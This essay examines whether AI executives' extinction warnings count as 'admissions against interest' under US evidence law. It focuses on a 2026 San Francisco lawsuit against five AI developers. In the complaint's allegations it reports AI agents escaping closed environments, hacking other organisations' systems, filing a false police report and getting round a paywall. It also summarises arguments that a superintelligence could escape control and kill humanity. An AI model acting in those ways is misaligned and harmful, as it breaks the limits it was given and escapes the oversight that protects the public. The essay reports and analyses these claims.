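# Are AI Executives' Catastrophe Warnings Admissions Against Interest?

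## The two evidence rules and the warnings they are applied to

Several heads of leading AI companies have said publicly that the technology they are building could kill very large numbers of people, or everyone, or slip permanently out of human control. Advocates of tighter regulation have quoted these warnings for years, and plaintiffs have quoted them since 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), for example, quotes them in a San Francisco suit brought by four organisations against five AI developers. Both groups treat the warnings as admissions, and such remarks are commonly called "admissions against interest". Most people find the reasoning natural: a chief executive has a strong reason to call the product safe, so a listener should probably believe one who calls it deadly.

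"Admission against interest" comes from the law of evidence, which distinguishes admissibility (whether a court will hear a piece of evidence) from weight (how much the evidence counts once heard). The phrase blends the names of two American doctrines under which a court can hear a damaging remark made outside the courtroom. The doctrines have different conditions and rationales, so it matters which one fits an executive's warning.

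### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the present hearing and that a party offers as evidence that its contents are true. Courts normally exclude it. Lawyers call the person who made the statement the declarant.

Whether a statement is hearsay depends on why it is offered as well as where it was made. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That statement is hearsay if a plaintiff offers it to persuade a jury that the threat is real, but not if the plaintiff offers it only to show that Altman had the danger in mind, which doesn't depend on whether he was right. The drafting committee's notes, printed with the federal rules in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), give another example. General Motors produced customers' letters of complaint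 to explain why it had cancelled a dealer's franchise. The letters were not hearsay because they were offered to show that General Motors had received complaints, whether or not the customers were right.

Courts distrust hearsay because they cannot test it. A witness may have misperceived something, may misremember it, or may describe it badly, and some writers add that the witness may be lying. The common law developed three safeguards against these dangers: the witness swears an oath, appears in person before the judge or jury, and answers the other side's questions. The drafters emphasized cross-examination most. None of these safeguards applies to a chief executive's remark quoted in a newspaper. Nobody in the courtroom can ask the executive what "really badly" covers, where the number came from, or whether the remark was partly a joke.

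Judges still admit a great deal of hearsay. The drafters thought it would be foolish to exclude imperfect evidence when nothing better exists, and they kept the common law's general ban with many exceptions. Most exceptions rest on some circumstance that makes the statement more trustworthy than ordinary talk, but the rule most useful to someone suing an AI company does not.

### The party admission

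A party admission is a party's own statement, offered against that party by its opponent. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) and sections 1220 to 1222 of the California Evidence Code govern these admissions. The party admission rule also covers some statements by people who speak or work for a party, which is how a company can make an admission.

The Missouri Supreme Court held in 1994 that a party's statement can be admitted as evidence against that party if it is relevant and the opponent offers it, according to the summary in Sources of Proof's *Section 7.46 Admissions of a Party-Opponent* (2014). The declarant need not be dead or missing, and the statement need not have hurt anyone when the declarant made it. It may be an opinion, and the declarant may have had no first-hand knowledge of the subject. The federal drafters wrote, "No guarantee of trustworthiness is required in the case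 of an admission."

Fairness between opponents justifies such generosity. The main complaint against hearsay is that the party it hurts never had a chance to question the speaker, and that complaint makes little sense when the party is the speaker. UNC School of Government's *Admission of Party Opponent [Rule 801(d)]* (2025), a guide to North Carolina practice, cites a 1977 decision that a person cannot object to having missed the chance to cross-examine himself. *Section 16.5 Admissions of a Party-Opponent* quotes what a Missouri appeals court said of such a party in 1992: "He already knows why he said what he said when he said it." This reasoning mostly applies to companies too. A company and its chief executive are different persons in law, but the company can normally put the executive on the stand to explain a remark.

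Under this rule, a company's opponent may use the company's statements against it, but the company may not use the rule to introduce its own reassuring statements. The North Carolina guide lists several criminal cases in which judges excluded a defendant's self-serving remarks for this reason.

The federal rules class these statements as "not hearsay", although they meet the definition of hearsay, while California treats them as hearsay that falls within an exception. In *Rule 801(d)'s Oxymoronic "Not Hearsay" Classification*, Stonefield (2011) traces the federal label to the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore and lists insults that judges and professors have used for it, including "Orwellian". The jury hears the statement under either classification, and Stonefield finds that the federal label has caused no serious practical trouble.

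### The statement against interest

The second doctrine applies to witnesses who cannot be brought to court. Under Federal Rule 804(b)(3) and section 1230 of the California Evidence Code, a court may hear an absent person's statement if it was so damaging to that person that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. Unlike the first doctrine, this one is based on an assumption about reliability, that people rarely harm themselves with falsehoods, and courts apply it only under certain conditions.

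First, the declarant must be unavailable. The federal rule recognises five grounds for this: a judge upholds a privilege not to testify, the witness defies an order to testify, the witness cannot remember the subject, death or illness prevents testimony, or the side that wants to use the statement has tried and failed to get the witness to court. For statements against interest, the House Judiciary Committee added a requirement in the 1970s that lawyers relying on the last ground must also have tried to obtain the witness's testimony, for instance by deposition. An executive is therefore not unavailable merely because they live abroad.

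The court must also find that the statement was damaging when the declarant made it, so damage that became apparent only later does not count. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, as worded since 2024, covers harm to money or property, the loss of a legal claim, and exposure to civil or criminal liability. The original drafters also wanted to include statements that would expose a person to "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace", but the House committee removed this as too weak a guarantee of reliability. California kept a version of it, which could matter for people whose warnings harmed only their standing among colleagues, if they harmed anything.

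Whether a statement is against interest can depend on the circumstances in which it is made. The drafters give the example of a suspect who confesses and names an accomplice. The confession easily qualifies if the suspect makes it to an acquaintance, but the same confession made in police custody may be an attempt to win favour with the authorities, in which case it does not qualify.

| | Party admission | Statement against interest |
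|---|---|---|
| Federal rule | 801(d)(2) | 804(b)(3) |
| California Evidence Code | 1220 to 1222 | 1230 |
| Whose words? | The party's, or those of certain people who speak or work for it | Anyone's |
| Who may offer it? | Only the party's opponent | Either side |
| Must the declarant be unavailable? | No | Yes |
| Must it have been damaging when made? | No | Yes, enough that a reasonable person would have said it only if believing it true |
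| Is first-hand knowledge necessary? | No | Yes |
| Reason for the rule | A party cannot complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself | People rarely harm themselves with falsehoods |

### One phrase for two rules

"Admission against interest" combines the noun from the first column with the qualifier from the second. The mixing of the two rules is old. In *Barber's Adm'r v. Bennett*, an 1888 Vermont case, the court mentioned an earlier Virginia decision that had justified the party rule by presuming that nobody speaks against his own interest unless he believes what he says. Lawyers still use the phrase for ordinary party admissions, as the Missouri guide notes.

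When the committee that maintains the federal rules of evidence restyled them in 2011, it removed the word "admissions" from the heading of Rule 801(d)(2). The committee explained in its note, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office edition, that a statement can fall under the rule "even if it 'admitted' nothing" and did the party no harm when made, and that the old word invited confusion with Rule 804(b)(3). Earlier notes had already established that if a party's own statement is offered by its opponent, it need not have been against the party's interest.

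The label matters because the two rules support different inferences. Suppose an advocate tells a legislator that an executive's estimate of the risk is an admission against interest. The word "admission" is fair, because the estimate would probably survive a hearsay objection in a suit against the executive's company. But a careless guess could survive the same objection, and so could a boast that helped the company when the executive made it. A judge who admits the estimate under the party rule has not decided whether it is likely to be true, but "against interest" suggests that someone has decided it is.

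Stonefield quotes a commentator who called party admissions "among the least trustworthy of all proof admissible at trial", which seems too harsh for everyday litigation. A driver who says "I went through the red light" was there, saw the light, and had good reason to keep quiet, so the remark is strong evidence even though the rule requires none of those things. Someone who makes a forecast about AI can't have been present at the event or seen it, because it hasn't happened yet, and whether they have good reason to keep quiet is disputed. A lawyer can still argue to a jury that a warning is believable because it went against the speaker's interests, but that argument is about weight, and the lawyer has to support it with facts about the speaker's situation.

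A plaintiff could hardly ever use the second rule directly, and get the presumption of truth with it, for statements by the executives now in question. Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, are alive and can testify. One of them might become unavailable by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination, if a judge upheld the claim, but a plaintiff suing that person's company could usually use the party rule instead. The requirement of first-hand knowledge would also be a problem. An executive may have seen a model misbehave in a test, but it is much harder to say what anyone knows first-hand about the end of humanity.

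An executive's warnings can also be admitted if the executive testifies and contradicts them. Until this month, a witness's earlier contradictory statement could be used in federal court to prove that what it said was true only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury at a trial, hearing, deposition or similar proceeding. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposed a change, described this as a very limited exemption in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). In an April 2026 order, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removed the oath requirement from 1 December for new cases and, where just and practicable, for pending ones. So an executive who now testifies that AI poses no grave danger can expect to hear old interviews read back, and the jury may treat them as evidence of the danger, whether or not the executive or the company is a party. California has had a similar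 rule for decades. The justification is again practical, since the witness is in court and can explain the contradiction.

### The warnings

Advocates and plaintiffs draw on dozens of remarks. Five occasions account for much of what they quote.

- 24 October 2014. Musk, answering a question from the audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said: "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." His guess was that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". The remarks appear in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014).
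- 25 February 2015. In a blog post, Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he wrote that the development of superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".
- 30 May 2023. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which consists of one sentence. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," it reads, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war."
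- 17 September 2025. Amodei said on stage in Washington that there was "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly", as reported in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).
- September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the odds of extinction within ten years above 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

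The exact words and settings matter legally as well as for scholarship. A news story that quotes Amodei is itself a reporter's out-of-court statement that Amodei said something, so a plaintiff would want the recording, a witness who was in the room, or Amodei's own confirmation.

In 2014, Musk ran a car company and a rocket company. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, he was answering a question about whether he planned to enter the field of AI. He had already invested in it the year before, when he, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher put $40 million into a start-up called Vicarious. He presents his answer as a guess in both published transcripts ("if I were to guess" in one, "if I had to guess" in the other). He then called for some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international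 level.

Altman's post also predates his present job. A reader who copied it to the forum LessWrong pointed out, in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*, that OpenAI did not yet exist. The San Francisco plaintiffs quote the post's famous sentence accurately, but in context Altman is ranking dangers more by severity than by likelihood. In the next sentence he concedes that other threats, such as an engineered virus, are more certain to happen, but he singles out machine intelligence because it could kill every last person. He thought it was "probably still somewhat far away". A decade later, according to the campaign group ControlAI, an interviewer asked whether he still believed superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind's existence, and he answered "Yes." If that account is right, he still held the view after founding an AI company.

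Another of Altman's lines from 2015 is quoted even more widely. In the complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs write that he said AI will probably lead to the end of the world, and they cite a Stanford web page from 2024. ControlAI's version begins with "I think", which the plaintiffs left out, and adds "but in the meantime there will be great companies created". The sentence reads at least partly like a joke. That would not exclude it under the party rule, which has little to do with reliability.

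The 2023 statement is the best documented. Its organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of its release. They included Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI. No leader of Meta had signed. The signatories also included Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor who wrote a well-known article on hearsay in 1974.

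Despite its many signatures, the sentence asserts little beyond a recommendation about priorities. It presupposes a risk of extinction worth reducing, but the signatories gave no size or date for that risk and did not say that their own products would be the cause. The organisers deliberately kept it to 22 words. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, told Roose that they wanted people who disagreed about the nature of the risks and the remedies to be able to sign. Leaving out specifics helped to gather signatures, but it makes the sentence less useful as proof of anything specific.

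Amodei's figure has the opposite problem, because he gave a precise number for an event he did not define. He gave it when Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, although the San Francisco plaintiffs write that he "announced" it. Amodei said "I really hate that term" before giving the 25 percent figure, and he also put the chance that things go "really, really well" at 75 percent. Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's own words would also cover disasters that most people survive. According to ControlAI's list, in October 2023 he gave a range of 10 to 25 percent for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which is closer to a definition but still short of extinction. If a plaintiff read out only the 25 percent figure,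 Federal Rule 106 would probably allow Anthropic to insist that the jury also hear the 75 percent figure.

Hubinger's statement is the most explicit of the five because he named the outcome, the odds and the period. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". In the same week Paul Christiano, who was joining OpenAI's board, wrote that if anyone built superintelligence without better methods of keeping it to human purposes, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Christiano's warning is conditional, so a company could accept it and still maintain that it will have those methods before it builds superintelligence.

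## Three views of what the warnings are worth

People disagree about what to conclude from the executives' warnings, though hardly anyone denies that the executives made them. Some treat the warnings as confessions from the people best placed to know, and others treat them as advertising or lobbying. A third group, which includes two of the writers most frightened of AI, thinks that studying executives is a poor way to find out whether AI is dangerous.

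### The complaint of 12 November 2026

Advocates who treat the warnings as confessions have now taken their case to court. In the San Francisco suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence, the AI arm of Musk's rocket company. Matthew Platkin, who filed the complaint for them, is a former attorney general of New Jersey, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned news report.

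Before discussing extinction, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs describe smaller cases of AI systems doing things nobody told them to do. They write that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their closed environments, reached the internet and broke into another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. Press reports then put the number of similar episodes under investigation at several companies in the dozens, then the hundreds, then the thousands. The plaintiffs list a few, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a way round a paywall to Georgia's vote counts.

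In the second paragraph, the plaintiffs write that "Defendants tell us" the technology poses catastrophic risks, including through cyberattacks and biological weapons. They add that the companies put "terrifying and intolerably high odds" on extreme devastation, up to the death of every human being, and expect AI to start improving itself soon without human help. This is the plaintiffs' paraphrase, and it attributes to all five companies what particular people said. The only numerical odds in the quotations that follow are Amodei's 25 percent.

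The plaintiffs then write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Much of the case depends on this step, in which they adopt as their own the claims they had until then only reported. They say that science and independent experts support the warnings, rather than asking the court to take the companies' word for them. They add that today's systems are already breaking the law on their own and are "the least capable they will ever be". The next paragraph consists only of the sentence "Defendants must be stopped."

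The plaintiffs also allege that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm, do not fully understand their own systems, and know that no reliable way to control them exists. Knowledge is central to the accusation, which CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) summarised as a charge that the companies "knowingly created" a technology that threatens humanity. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, made the same point, saying that executives warn of catastrophe, keep building, and acknowledge that they "cannot reliably control" the result.

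The plaintiffs introduce the quotations only after this. Three are from Altman: his line about the end of the world, his blog post about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and a remark in a 2016 *New Yorker* profile that he "prep[s] for survival". The plaintiffs attribute his preparations to the risk of AI attacking people, although in the profile he also talked about a synthetic virus and nuclear war. They also cite Amodei's 25 percent figure and add that the threat includes a large biological attack. That addition comes from a July 2023 Reuters report, published more than two years before he gave the figure, so the plaintiffs have joined two separate statements.

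They quote Musk's phrase "summoning the demon" and his 2023 comment that AI could bring "civilization destruction". For Google, they cite a research paper from its laboratory DeepMind instead of an executive. They report the paper's view that AI matching human intelligence in most or all areas could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could do harms that "permanently destroy humanity". The mildest quotation is from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who mentioned "many important concerns", including keeping superintelligence under human control "so it serves rather than endangers us".

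The newest item is an amended registration statement from Anthropic, dated two days before the plaintiffs filed. A company gives this document to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares. In it, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do enormous harm. According to the plaintiffs, Anthropic's position is that all the world's insurers together might be unable to cover the harm.

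These quotations range from a half-joke to a formal disclosure, and in severity from the end of the world to "concerns". This variety supports the view that the warnings are admissions, because it makes them hard to dismiss as slips of the tongue. Competitors who agree about little else have been saying related things for more than a decade, to conference audiences, senators and now investors.

The plaintiffs sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice can be unlawful under this statute because it breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

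- using AI systems to improve AI systems in a repeating cycle;
- developing AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

A plaintiff could try to prove the hacking from computer logs, without quoting any executive. The warnings would be most useful for supporting the claim about catastrophic risk, which depends much more on a forecast.

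The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, roughly an activity that harms the health or property of many people at once. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that they allege danger to public health and interference with property such as computer systems. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property of their own. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's lawsuit against the insurer Aetna.

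According to EconoTimes, the order they want would require each developer to stop developing or deploying systems more capable than the best it had on the day of filing. It would also require the developers to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. As described, the order would let the companies keep selling the systems they already had.

In a blog analysis of the complaint, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of control problems increasingly persuasive but calls the claims about existential threats speculative. He thinks the plaintiffs will find it considerably harder to justify the particular injunction they seek. Judging by the Law360 headline *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say*, lawyers had also expressed doubts about such suits.

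The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Meta declined to comment, according to a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny cites. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, and no ruling seems to have followed by early December. State attorneys general are suing OpenAI separately.

### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the case for treating the warnings as admissions looks something like this:

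1. Leaders of the main AI companies have said that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe, possibly everyone's death.
2. They know the technology better than almost anyone else, and they stand to lose by calling it deadly.
3. When people who know a product well stand to lose by calling it dangerous, and call it dangerous anyway, they are probably right.
4. Independent experts agree with them, and existing systems already act against their makers' intentions.
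5. So the danger is real.
6. The companies cannot reliably control their systems, and they know it.
7. The law forbids a business to expose the public knowingly to a grave danger that it cannot control.
8. So a court should stop the companies from building anything more capable.

One argument that the danger is real is that the executives know the technology and warned about it despite having reason to keep quiet. A second argument relies on experts and incidents, and would work even if no executive had ever spoken. The plaintiffs make the second argument in their opening paragraphs, where they say that the companies are right because science supports them. They don't say there that the warnings are believable because the executives had reason not to give them.

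Outside court, advocates rely more on who is speaking, because a legislator or newspaper reader who can't judge a machine learning paper can still judge a person's motives. "Even the people selling it say it might kill us" needs no technical knowledge, and it appeals to the same instinct as the rule on statements against interest.

The warnings also help to show that the companies went ahead knowingly, as premises 6 and 7 require. An executive who says that AI might kill everyone has at least thought of the possibility, even if wrong about the odds. Someone who rejects premises 2 and 3 entirely could still accept that the companies knew of a possible danger.

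The moral force of the case comes from premise 7. In a passage that ABC News quotes, the plaintiffs write that no other industry "is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, and that some of these products could kill everybody. They are asking for AI companies to be treated like companies in other industries. If a drug company's chief executive said that a new pill had a one in four chance of going really badly for the world, few people would want to wait for the trial's results before stopping it.

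In Hetzscholdt's version of the plaintiffs' central claim, companies that acknowledge a possible catastrophe and "cannot demonstrate" adequate control should not be free to continue without legal intervention. The plaintiffs would have to prove less than under premise 6, because the companies would have to show that they can control their systems. He also thinks the plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding of a system as inability to control it. He points out that nobody can predict aircraft or medicines with complete certainty either, and that regulators allow them because people can test, limit and monitor the risks.

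### Hype, favourable rules and distraction

Many critics reject premise 2. In their view the executives lost nothing by calling AI deadly, and probably gained.

Brian Merchant, then a technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, argued in "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be" (March 2023) that apocalyptic talk served OpenAI as marketing. On this account, a company that warns its product might end civilisation is also boasting that the product is powerful. A business that hears a tool may upend the world has reason to buy access before its competitors do, and an investor has reason to want a share.

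Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong", to describe criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and then objects to the consequences. If he is right, advocates who repeat an executive's warning help advertise the product. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make a similar argument in *The AI Con* (2025). People who predict an AI paradise and people who predict an AI apocalypse both expect enormously powerful machines, and Bender and Hanna think both groups exaggerate what the technology is.

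Other critics think executives stand to gain favourable regulation from the warnings. Their usual charge is "regulatory capture", which strictly means that an agency has come to serve the industry it is supposed to police. In arguments about AI, people mostly use the term for an earlier step, in which a large company asks for rules that it can afford to follow but its smaller competitors cannot. Altman gave these critics an example in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems.

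The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, gave the charge its best-known form a few weeks later in "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed a story about Prohibition from the economist Bruce Yandle, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked and bootleggers did because they made money selling it illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a government-approved cartel protected from start-ups and open-source software, and he thought the bootleggers usually win.

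Two computer scientists made the open-source argument that October. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with freely available models. He said these companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", which lobbyists were using to argue for damaging laws. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on X of attempting regulatory capture. He feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI, and thought the campaign over extinction risk would bring this about.

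The argument became more political in 2025. In June Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He said Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. In October Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. A month later, a senator was alarmed by Anthropic's report of an AI-assisted hacking campaign, and LeCun told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him.

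Sacks has since repeated the charge about a much more detailed proposal. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require leading developers to assess their risks and submit to outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). On this view, a company's request for regulation counts against the regulation, and a warning that comes with draft legislation is especially suspect.

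At least one group of plaintiffs suspects a different kind of collusion. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit, which CBS News had reported, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company illegally agreed to slow AI development. Some of these companies also face a suit because they won't stop developing AI.

Other critics care most about the harms AI is already doing. In March 2023, Musk and many others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, published a reply the same month. They objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary digital minds and passed over the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few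 hands. They also wanted to hold the builders responsible, and talk of a machine escaping human control can make the machine seem to blame instead.

The journal *Nature* discussed the theme that June in an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also thought the subject lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of AI's risks, while the people already affected go unheard.

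These critics disagree about politics. Andreessen and Sacks want less regulation, while Gebru and her colleagues want more, aimed at different things. Some also have competing interests, as investors or as makers of chips and open models. But they all believe that people who warn of extinction lose little by it, or even profit from it.

The critics' argument can hold even if the executives are sincere. Andreessen's bootleggers may be insincere, but a person can be both Baptist and bootlegger, and a chief executive may truly fear AI while also noticing that the fear is good for business. The critics need only show that the rewards for giving the warning were large enough to explain why someone would give it whether or not it was true. If they were, the warning didn't harm the speaker's interests, so a listener can't cite such harm as a reason to believe it. Judging whether the rewards were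 that large requires evidence about fundraising, lobbying and what the speakers did in private.

Rapid progress in AI also weakens the complaint about rules less than the complaint about hype. Critics who think the companies exaggerate their systems' abilities have to explain the break-ins of 2026, while critics who think the companies want to shut out competitors can accept that the systems are very powerful, since a more powerful technology is more worth monopolising.

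### Yudkowsky and Soares: examine the technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In an online supplement to the book, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they answer the title's question with "No" and spend most of the reply explaining why the executives' motives should not matter much.

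They concede that the executives may be drumming up hype or trying to look responsible to worried researchers and lawmakers. "These questions don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave," they write. A product can still be dangerous even if the company exploits talk of danger to sell it. Anyone who wants to know whether the work is dangerous has to study the technology rather than press releases.

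Yudkowsky and Soares apply this in both directions, saying that whether talking about danger is profitable or unprofitable has no effect on whether the danger is real. Their point is aimed at people who dismiss the warnings as hype, but it is just as awkward for those who call them admissions against interest, because it implies that an unprofitable warning doesn't make the danger any more real than a profitable one does. So although Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the San Francisco plaintiffs that AI development must stop, they would not use premise 3 to argue for it.

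They argue instead that a sufficiently capable AI will have drives and goals of its own, that training will give it ends nobody intended, and that a superintelligence pursuing such ends would have both a motive and the means to kill humanity. They ask readers to judge those claims and to consider whether people can build an AI that stays friendly once it is smarter than they are. Anyone who can explain how to do so has a reply that doesn't depend on what Altman or Amodei stood to gain.

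Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the hype theory's implication that the idea of AI catastrophe came from companies with something to sell. They say that researchers with no corporate incentive, themselves included, were warning against a race to build smarter-than-human AI years before the companies existed. By their account, they spoke to Altman and Musk before the two helped found OpenAI, and told them that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger systems.

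They then list people who are worried now and have no AI company to promote: academics, members of Congress, the late Pope, and Lina Khan, who in 2023 chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency. Khan called herself an optimist and put the chance that AI kills everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent". They add a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist, a few whistleblowers and hundreds of nervous researchers. The list is meant to show that "the companies made it up" is a bad reason not to look at the arguments, though by their own principles it does not prove the danger.

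They also don't defend the executives' honesty. They find some cynicism reasonable, and they accuse the laboratories of routinely playing down the danger. For example, they write that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he left out the threat he had called the greatest in his 2015 blog post, and listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy as areas of concern. That omission would be odd if fear were mainly a sales pitch. They find it "very strange" to leap from "the heads of these labs are liars" to the conclusion that AI could pose no severe threat.

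They concede that asking whether chief executives can raise money by talking about danger "can tell us a little about how much to trust the CEOs", though not much about the danger itself.

### Where the views part

The most obvious disagreement is over whether the warnings harm their speakers' interests. Advocates who rely on the speakers' candour have to show that they do, while critics who see hype or lobbying have to show that they don't. Yudkowsky and Soares can leave the question open. It is partly factual, and the answer may differ between a researcher who resigns, a chief executive on a stage and a company about to sell shares.

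A second question is whether a sincere prediction is likely to be right, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that the speakers had sacrificed a great deal by giving the warnings. Executives may be more like forecasters who hold an opinion than like the witnesses in Premise 3, who know a fact and would prefer to hide it. If so, their sincerity shows only what their opinion is.

Yudkowsky and Soares are surely right that a speaker's profits cannot change how a machine will behave. The advocates can agree, because their question is what a listener should believe. A listener who can't check the machine may learn something from who is speaking and what that person stands to lose by speaking. So the two sides disagree about how much of the technical argument an ordinary judge, legislator or voter can follow, and what such a person should do about the parts they can't follow.

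People also want different things from the warnings. A plaintiff who wants to show that a company knew of a possible danger can use an executive's remark even if the forecast behind it was poor, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no reason to object to that. A critic who thinks the executives never believed their own words would object, since pretending to fear a danger doesn't show knowledge of it. But that critic then has to say what follows if a company frightened the public for profit, and the answer may be no better for the company.

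## Whose statement counts against which company

A court can't treat the five competitors as one speaker, although the San Francisco plaintiffs do so in their opening paragraphs. Amodei's 25 percent estimate may be evidence against Anthropic, but Meta could object that it is hearsay because he doesn't work for Meta. If all five companies stood trial together, the judge would normally tell the jury to weigh each remark only against the company responsible for it. A plaintiff therefore has to connect every warning to a particular defendant, and two of the most famous warnings are hard to connect to any of the five.

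### How words become a company's own

Companies speak only through people, so the rules have to settle which people count. The text of the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay* gives a plaintiff four main routes:

- The company made the statement itself, as Anthropic did when it described catastrophic risks in its registration statement.
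- Someone else made the statement, and the company adopted it or showed that it believed it.
- Someone whom the company had authorised to speak on the subject made the statement.
- An employee or other agent made the statement, on a matter within the scope of the job and while still in the job.

Indiana University's teaching outline *Things Arbitrarily Excluded from Hearsay Under Rule 801(d)* gives several examples. A landlord who installs more lights after a tenant complains of a dark and creepy parking lot has adopted the complaint. A press officer has express authority to speak for a company, and a chief executive has implied authority because of rank. A maintenance man who empties the bins has no authority to speak for his employer, but his remark that he has seen people throwing away toxic waste improperly counts against it because the bins are his job. The rule also covers statements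 by conspirators, which would matter mainly in the separate suit accusing several AI companies of agreeing to slow down.

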